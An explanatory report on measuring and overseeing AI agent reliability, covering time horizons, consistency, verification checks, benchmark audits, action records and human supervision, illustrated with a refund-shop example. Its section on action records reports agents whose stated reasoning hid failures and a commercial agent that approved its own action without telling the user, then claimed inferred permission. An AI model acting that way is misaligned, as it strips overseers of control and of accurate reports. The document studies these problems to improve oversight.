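An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of ten minutes. Each additional nine of reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, divides the task length by about ten.

One explanation for such a pattern is that a task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Likewise, if the refund agent handles 98% of requests correctly and the shop gives it disputes that take ten times as long, we would expect it to handle only about 82% (0.98¹⁰) of the disputes correctly.

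Ord's formula fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts 19 minutes at 80%, and METR measured 15. The formula did much worse on Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. It predicts 93 minutes at 80%, but METR measured 27, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anyone who used the formula to choose tasks for that model would have accepted some more than three times too long for 80% reliability.

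Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task continues. Hamilton's model changes the formula to

*t* = *T*₅₀ × (ln(*p*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*),

where *k* = 1 gives the constant rate and smaller values mean that the risk falls. He estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6, the agent with a 12-hour horizon reaches 80% on tasks of 1.8 hours and 99% only on tasks of about 37 seconds. For Opus 4.5 the prediction at 80% becomes 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 but still too long. Ord admits that he finds this model's results puzzling.

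METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but its estimate of the length of task AI systems can complete 99% of the time is about 20 times higher. Ord therefore calls these 99% estimates "deeply uncertain".

The risk of failure may not fall during a task at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If each task has a constant risk per minute, but the risk is higher for some tasks than for others, nearly all the successes among long tasks come from the easier ones, where success declines slowly. The overall curve then flattens, as though the agent had become more dependable the longer it worked.

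Repeated runs help separate these explanations because they show whether an agent keeps failing the same tasks. Using METR's data on such runs, Zhao found that the results for five leading models on the older tasks were more consistent with a risk that rises during a task, though they could also mean that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. On METR's newer tasks, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's whole analysis also relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

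METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. An organisation that needs 99% success therefore has to measure the success rate on its own work. This is easier for the refund shop because its tasks are short and it receives 1,000 of them a day.

### Why average accuracy hides inconsistent behaviour

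Even an accurate success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task, the average would be the same, but a user would find it much harder to decide which tasks to give it.

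Imagine two refund agents with the same 2% error rate and the same expected loss. The first always makes the same mistakes, such as refusing every refund for an item bought with a gift card. The second has a 2% chance of getting any request wrong. The shop can find the first agent's mistake and send gift-card orders to a clerk, but it can't do this for the second agent, whose errors aren't confined to one kind of request. A customer with a bad claim can also keep asking. If the second agent decides independently each time, five attempts give him nearly a 10% chance of at least one payment. The first agent would refuse him every time, but it would also refuse an honest customer who used a gift card, however often she appealed.

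In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to measure such differences. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds and cancelled bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

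They ran each task five times under identical conditions. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. An agent that solves 80% of tasks every time and never solves the rest has a consistency of 1. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a long-run consistency of only 0.36, and a 33% chance of solving a given task in five out of five runs.

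Consistency was one of four dimensions, which they divided into 12 measures.

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical runs of each task | Low across all models, with smaller ones often matching or beating larger ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, tool faults and altered data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
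| Predictability | The agent rated its own confidence after each task | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but was an uneven guide to which tasks had failed |
| Safety | A language model judged whether each run broke any rules, and how seriously | Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, even though accuracy rose a lot. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but don't rule out other explanations.

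The sensitivity to rewording is a problem for the shop because two customers rarely describe a broken vase in the same words. The most common rule violation on τ-bench, across all models, was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the violation the shop has most reason to fear.

The finding on predictability limits what the shop can leave to the agent's own judgement. If an agent reports 90% confidence on every request and is right 90% of the time, its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but its ratings don't help the shop decide which requests to send to a clerk. To help with that, the agent has to report lower confidence on the requests it gets wrong.

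The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement and leave it out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide rare but serious harm. They also argue that how reliable an agent needs to be should depend on how autonomous it is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

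The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety. With only 26 customer-service tasks, small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight. Newer evidence suggests that inconsistency remains a problem. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

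The same model can also perform very differently in different software. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% on ShellBench in one agent program and 38.1% in another. Zhu and Cai argue for assessing the configured system, which includes the model, the software that gives it tools and memory, the environment, and whoever delegates the work. The shop's 2% error rate therefore applies only to the setup it tried. If the shop changes the software, it needs to run the trial again, even if it keeps the same model.

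## Checking outputs before they take effect

A refund agent that gets 2% of requests wrong may still be usable if something catches most of the wrong decisions before any money moves. Whether that is practical depends on the task's verifiability, meaning how accurately someone can check an output and how much effort that takes compared with producing it. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take a minute to check, while a forecast of next year's sales can't be checked until next year.

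*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists verifiability as a task characteristic. Its examples range from mathematical proofs, which are easy to verify, to open-ended research, where whoever delegates the work must either trust the agent or take on laborious oversight.

A check must use evidence from outside the agent, so asking the agent whether it is sure doesn't count. Zhu and Cai apply this requirement to policy compliance and important side effects as well as to task success.

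Some parts of a refund are much easier to verify than others. Software can compare the amount with the price paid almost instantly and for almost nothing. To find out whether a vase arrived broken, the shop could ask the customer to send it back before issuing the refund. If postage costs $12, doing this for all 1,000 requests would cost $12,000 a day to prevent an expected loss of $1,200. For a single $60 refund, the $12 is worth spending only if the agent has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, even if the returned parcel always settles the question. The shop might therefore ask for the item back only from customers who have made several earlier claims.

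### What each kind of check can establish

| Kind of check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program meets its written specification in every case the proof covers | Whether the specification is right |
| Rule in code, or comparison with a database | An action meets a stated condition, such as a maximum amount | Anything that depends on interpretation or on facts missing from the records |
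| Test suite | The output works in the cases the testers chose | Whether it works in other cases |
| Second model | The output looks right to a system that can read ordinary text | Whether both models have made the same mistake |
| Expert judgement | The output suits its purpose, even if nobody wrote that purpose down | Whether another expert would agree |

The guarantees get weaker further down the table, but the checks can handle a wider range of outputs.

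A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a program meets its specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers produced such a proof and stated that it relies on assumptions about the hardware, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine). The shop could in principle prove that its payment software never refunds more than the returns policy allows. If the policy included postage by mistake, the proof would still hold, but the shop would overpay.

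Simpler checks are enough for most of the shop's rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the 126 requirements for agents in three benchmarks, covering airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and that 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. In the airline benchmark, an agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the designers had put the rule against this in the model's instructions but not in the cancellation software.

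When the rules appeared only in the instructions, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Moving the rules into code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try something permitted. The 74% figure is only a rough guide to what a business would find, partly because a language model wrote the medical requirements.

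Rules in code don't work well where someone has to interpret what a customer means. One airline requirement forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues note that code could block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". That would also deny it to customers who ask in other words.

A database comparison can reveal side effects as well as errors in the main task. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites AppWorld, a benchmark that checks the state of applications to see whether an agent has finished its task and whether it has changed anything else. The shop could first apply the agent's proposed changes to a copy of its database, and hold the payment if anything outside the customer's order changes.

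### How many errors remain after a check

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the check catches, and *r* the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. Among the outputs that pass, the share that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)].

Suppose the shop adds a check that catches 90% of wrong decisions and rejects 1% of good ones. It catches 18 of the 20 wrong decisions each day and lets two through. It rejects about ten of the 980 good decisions and passes the other 970. Two of the 972 decisions that pass are therefore wrong, or about 0.2%.

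The expected daily loss falls from $1,200 to $120, but a clerk must now review 28 rejected decisions a day. If the clerk decides them all correctly, the check saves money overall as long as each review costs less than about $39, which is the $1,080 reduction in losses divided by 28.

If the agent's error rate fell to 0.2%, the same check would catch about two wrong decisions a day and still reject ten good ones. The clerk could then approve every rejected decision without reading it and be right more than four times out of five, so he would have little reason to keep reading carefully.

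The share of errors caught is the hardest of the three numbers to measure. The shop could have its staff write 200 wrong decisions, mix them with good ones and count how many the check catches. If it caught 180, that would support the 90% figure, but only for the kinds of mistakes the staff thought to plant.

### When the agent and the check make the same mistake

If half of the agent's errors happen because customers lie about damage, and the check is a second model reading the same messages, the check cannot detect those errors. Ten of the day's 20 wrong decisions therefore pass, and the check catches nine of the other ten. That leaves 11 wrong decisions among about 981 that pass, or 1.1%, with an expected loss of $660 a day.

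The check would still catch 90% of the errors the staff planted, so that test would not reveal the problem. A third model reading the same messages might catch the one visible error that got through, but it would also miss the other ten. The shop would gain more from a different source of information, such as the courier's delivery record or the returned vase.

The agent and the check can also fail together without sharing a false input, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests are ordinary and 100 are hard. The agent gets 1% of the ordinary requests wrong and 11% of the hard ones, which gives 9 + 11 = 20 errors. The check misses 5% of errors on ordinary requests and 55% on hard ones, an average of 10% across all requests. Multiplying the two averages suggests that two errors a day will pass. The expected number is actually

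9 × 0.05 + 11 × 0.55 = 6.5,

because the agent makes most of its errors where the check is weakest. Ghanem expresses the difference as a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

share of outputs that are wrong and pass = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance.

In this example, the covariance is 0.0065 − 0.002 = 0.0045.

Ghanem also proposes a way to measure independence, the coincident-failure ratio:

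ρ = (share of outputs that are wrong and pass) / (error rate × miss rate on planted errors).

Someone other than the agent has to plant the errors. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the check fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 means the check is better at catching this agent's errors than the planted ones. For the shop with the lying customers, ρ is 0.011 / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5.5, because the check misses 55% of the agent's own errors but only 10% of the planted ones.

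To calculate the ratio, the shop needs another way to find out which of the decisions that passed were wrong. It could ask a random sample of customers to return the goods, though it would need a large sample if such errors were rare.

Ghanem cites several experiments that suggest independence is uncommon, but reports no new one. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in 2026 with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The failures again coincided, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

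Using a variety of programs still helps. In the 2026 experiment, taking the majority answer of three programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. But Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Both 2026 papers are preprints.

A more capable checker may not be more independent of the agent it checks. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. If the shop replaces its second model with a better one, the new model may catch more planted errors but also share more of the agent's mistakes.

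The shop also cannot assume that the two models are independent just because it buys them from different companies. A long-standing engineering standard treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring ρ for each pair of systems and each type of error, and measuring it again whenever either model changes.

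Clerks can lose their independence too, because a clerk who sees the agent's decision and reasons before reading the complaint may adopt them. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but a click alone adds very little information.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

Some tasks are hard to check as a whole but contain parts that are easy to check. Tomašev and his co-authors propose "contract-first decomposition", in which nobody delegates a task until there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until every part can be verified with an available method, such as a formal proof or an automated test.

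For refunds, the method splits "settle this complaint" into finding the order, confirming the date, identifying the reason for the complaint, calculating the amount, choosing where to send the money and writing a reply. Code can check the order, date, amount and destination, so a second model or a clerk needs to check only the reason and the reply.

The method works less well for deciding whether the vase was broken, because the shop can't check the answer without new evidence, however finely it divides the question. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that verification is fallible, since people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and some errors emerge long after a task is complete. They also accept that for small, routine tasks, arranging and verifying the work may cost more than the work is worth.

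A more general objection is that actions can be correct individually but wrong in combination. Suppose one agent handles refunds and another handles replacements, and a customer reports a broken vase to both. The first refunds $60, which is no more than she paid, and the second sends a new vase, which the policy allows for damaged goods. Each action passes its own check, but the customer now has both the money and a vase. Tomašev and colleagues describe a deliberate version, in which someone divides a harmful project into harmless-looking tasks and the harm appears only when the results are combined.

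Small errors also accumulate across parts, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each of ten parts is right 99.8% of the time after checking, and the errors are independent, the whole task has a 2% error rate, the same rate the refund agent has without a check.

The shop therefore also needs checks on the whole outcome. A rule capping the combined value of refunds and replacements at the value of the order would have stopped the double compensation. But someone has to think of the rule, and the number of possible interactions grows quickly as the shop adds parts.

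### What audits of coding tests found

Programming is one of the easiest fields in which to check an AI system's work automatically, because tests can run the code. Even there, audits have found serious faults in widely used tests.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests of the repair and doesn't break older tests of the surrounding code. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

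OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular details of implementation and rejected other correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
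- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model kept failing. That is about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. As models solve more of the sound problems, faulty tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

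OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description alone. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of original repairs. A test is a much weaker check once the system has learned the expected answer, because the system can pass without being able to solve similar problems.

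OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

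The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which is the most dangerous kind of fault for anyone who relies on tests to stop bad work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review, which relied more on AI agents.

Both audits examined the tests themselves, while METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether solutions that passed were good enough to use. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers "merge" the changes they accept. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

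METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these, which shows how much expert judgement can vary. METR used this figure as its baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the model's adjusted score would be 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes only for their style or for not meeting the project's coding standards, but they rejected others because they broke other code or failed to solve the original problem. Changes that repair one fault and break something else are a practical example of the composition problem.

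The study improved on an earlier METR comparison, which covered one model on 18 much larger tasks and used METR's own staff as reviewers, but it still has important limits. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later ones may do better. METR says that better instructions might resolve many of the problems, and that its results don't establish a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

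METR found little evidence of tests rejecting good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed change for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI looked only at problems where a strong model kept failing. A check that rarely rejects good work can still cause many of the rejections that remain once a system is good.

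The shop could test its check in a similar way. Clerks would decide a random sample of requests that had passed the check, without seeing the agent's answers. They would also decide some old requests that other clerks had already settled. If they disagreed with 5% of the old decisions, the shop could learn very little about the agent from a 5% disagreement with its answers.

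## Seeing failures in time to stop them

Even a good check lets some wrong decisions through. If the refund agent can pay customers without approval, someone has to notice its failures in time to stop them. That depends on how well its overseers can see what it is doing and how quickly they can act.

### What a record of actions should contain

Suppose a customer complains that the refund for her $60 vase never arrived. To find out why, the shop needs several kinds of record.

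| What to record | Refund example | Where the record should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The message, order details and returns policy the agent received | The software that supplied them |
| Action | An instruction to pay $60 to a particular card | The payment system |
| Resulting state | Whether $60 left the shop's account, and where it went | The payment provider |
| Identity | Which agent acted, in which version, and for whom | The login system |
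| Permissions | The payment limit in force, and any clerk's approval | The access-control system |

If the shop recorded only the instructions, it couldn't tell whether a refund had arrived or the provider had rejected it. If the agent used a clerk's login, nobody could later tell whether the clerk or the agent had made a payment. IMDA recommends managing agents' identities and access so that their actions are traceable.

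In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that help run computer networks and IT services. They treat the trace of an agent's tool use as a required output, so that a reviewer can judge whether the evidence the agent gathered justified its actions. They also found fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for those that change configurations.

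The records should come from the systems around the agent because its own account may be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people using Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and side dishes. The log recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

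An agent's explanation of its reasons is no more reliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and their reports concealed failures. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less dependable for monitoring.

Even the record of who approved an action needs an independent source. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes tests of five commercial agents. When Anthropic's Claude was set to "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, and the researchers found evidence of the self-approval in their browser's technical log. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but if the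 shop's payment tool worked this way, the manager would think a clerk had approved payments that nobody had seen.

### Whether there is time to intervene

Good records don't help if the shop reads them too late. Functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that keep equipment in a safe state, has a simple condition for this:

time to detect + time to respond < time before harm occurs.

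The response includes deciding what to do and carrying it out, so the left-hand side is the intervention time.

In process industries such as chemicals, engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time, which is the time from the failure to the hazardous event if no safety system acts. For example, a reactor might burst 12 minutes after its cooling pump fails. The temperature takes four minutes to reach the alarm level. The operator then needs five minutes to find the cause and one to open a valve, and the pressure takes another three to stop rising. The total is 13 minutes, one more than the process safety time. Only eight minutes remain when the alarm sounds, so an operator who counted the 12 minutes from the alarm would overestimate the time left.

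ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines the "fault tolerant time interval" as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. This interval is often far too short for a person to respond. If a faulty steering motor could push a car out of its lane in half a second, a driver who takes a second to react can't prevent it, but software could do so by testing the motor every 20 milliseconds and cutting its power within another 50. The US military's categories of software control also depend on whether an operator has time to intervene.

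For the refund agent, suppose software compares the agent's payments with the order records every hour, and a clerk needs 30 minutes to investigate a mismatch and stop the payment. An error made just after one comparison can go undetected for an hour, so the intervention time is 90 minutes. If the shop holds each payment for four hours, the clerk has 150 minutes to spare. If payments are instant, the clerk can't stop any of them. The shop has to use the longest detection time rather than the average of half an hour, because the average would leave out errors caught too late to stop the payment.

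The 30 minutes also depends on a clerk being at work. If everyone leaves at 6 pm and returns at 9 am, an error made at 7 pm goes through at 11 pm. The shop could put someone on call, extend the hold overnight, or let the software freeze any payment that doesn't match. An automatic freeze is the fastest response, though it will sometimes delay a legitimate refund.

The answer also depends on the kind of failure, because the hourly comparison can find only errors that show up in the records.

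| Failure | How the shop finds out | Longest intervention time | Does a four-hour hold suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issues the same refund twice | Hourly comparison | 90 minutes | Yes |
| The agent misreads a clause of the returns policy | A clerk samples decisions every morning | At least 24 hours 30 minutes | No |
| A customer lies about damage | Possibly never | No limit | No |

The shop could shorten the second time by sampling every hour. No realistic hold would be long enough for the third, so the shop has to prevent the error or accept the loss.

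Letting the agent act under observation is therefore an option only if the clerk watching the payments can usually intervene in time. He couldn't do so with instant payments, because the money would leave as soon as the agent sent it.

### The limits of human supervision

The condition so far assumes that the clerk notices what is in front of him. International guidance on functional safety and AI, reissued as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce risk enough and can even add to it. In its example, a driver takes over from his self-driving car because he doesn't know there is black ice on the road and can't see why the car is driving so cautiously.

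The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes taking over when the machine fails. But an operator who rarely does the work loses the skill to do it. After a year of watching the refund agent, a clerk may have settled very few complaints himself, yet the ones that reach him will be the hardest.

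Watching for rare events is difficult too. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial once a second for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. The pointer made 12 of these double jumps every half-hour, or one in every 150 movements. People missed about 15% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The refund agent makes one mistake in 50 decisions. If it improved to one in 500, the shop would lose less money, but the clerk's job would be duller and he would probably pay less attention.

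People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make these problems worse, because they produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them and ask for permission so often that users start approving without paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies linking heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking. Some of that evidence is preliminary, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's prediction.

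In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thought the policies could also do harm by making a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifting blame onto the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

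Much of Green's evidence was about people using predictions, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, rather than people supervising agents. But his burden of proof works well for judging whether a task is suitable for an agent. The shop shouldn't count the clerk as a safeguard until it has measured how many errors he catches.

### Two experiments on supervising agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading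 private data.

The people who judged every action still approved about 40% of the excessive ones. The automatic reviewer let through about 46%. The group with standing rules let through the most, about 60%, even though they saw only 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the excessive actions still came to them for a decision, and they usually approved them. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

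These figures don't necessarily show carelessness, because participants may have liked some of the extra actions. Yan counted any action outside the original request as excessive, whether or not the user minded. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one feature. Still, approval is a weak safeguard if people fail to stop two in five unrequested actions when they have only 18 to consider.

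Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined whether people could spot an agent's mistakes after it had finished. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In six cases the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the right answer.

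The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a checklist of what a correct answer required. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But several participants defended wrong answers by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable, which suggests that a tidy account of the steps can mislead people.

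For the third study, the researchers redesigned the display, adding a checklist linked to the evidence and to the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display. They were right 73% of the time with the old display and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. They spotted wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

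Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. For the same reason, their accuracy may overstate what people would manage in normal work, where redoing the agent's work would defeat the purpose of having it.

### What users of coding agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes how people supervise agents outside experiments. It covers millions of interactions, some with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and some through the service that other companies use to build products on Anthropic's models.

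By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

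That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. The Decoder describes the rise in interruptions as slight, and even experienced users didn't interrupt the agent in about 91% of turns. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that someone caught a dangerous mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many mistakes users missed, or whether they stepped in early enough.

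The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

In the data from other companies' products, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, which are harder to follow. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. Anthropic judged most of the actions low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

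Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from less friction, but Yan's results give some independent support to its doubts about approval as a safeguard. They don't show that watching agents and interrupting them works better. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, since programmers can test code before releasing it.

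### Fewer approvals, and checks on the approver

A common reply is that people supervise badly because designers ask them to approve too much. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two programs that decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval, one referring five actions a day and the other 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, someone reviewing 500 is approving requests out of habit, so he is more likely to let a dangerous action through than if he had only five to read. Referring every action to a person can therefore be less safe than referring only some.

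The same reasoning applies to the shop, where reading all 1,000 requests at three minutes each would take 50 hours a day. Suppose software can pick out 100 hard requests that contain 11 of the day's 20 errors, and a clerk with time to read them properly catches 90% of those errors. He stops about ten errors in five hours. Clerks who read everything would have to catch half of all errors to stop as many. The advantage shrinks if the hard requests are hard for the clerk too. If he catches only half of the errors in them, he stops five or six, and clerks who read everything could match that by catching just over a quarter of all errors.

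In Yan's experiment, the group with fewer prompts let more excessive actions through, which complicates the reply. But 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment wasn't much of a test of fatigue. It does suggest that asking fewer questions isn't enough if people still approve dangerous actions. The shop can forbid some actions outright, such as paying a card that wasn't used for the order, and leave the clerk to decide cases that need judgement.

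The placement of the remaining approvals also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they were already most involved in planning. Approvals at that stage can miss failures, because an agent may not follow its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced programmers tend to treat the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. For refunds, approval is safer just before the money moves, when the amount and destination are fixed.

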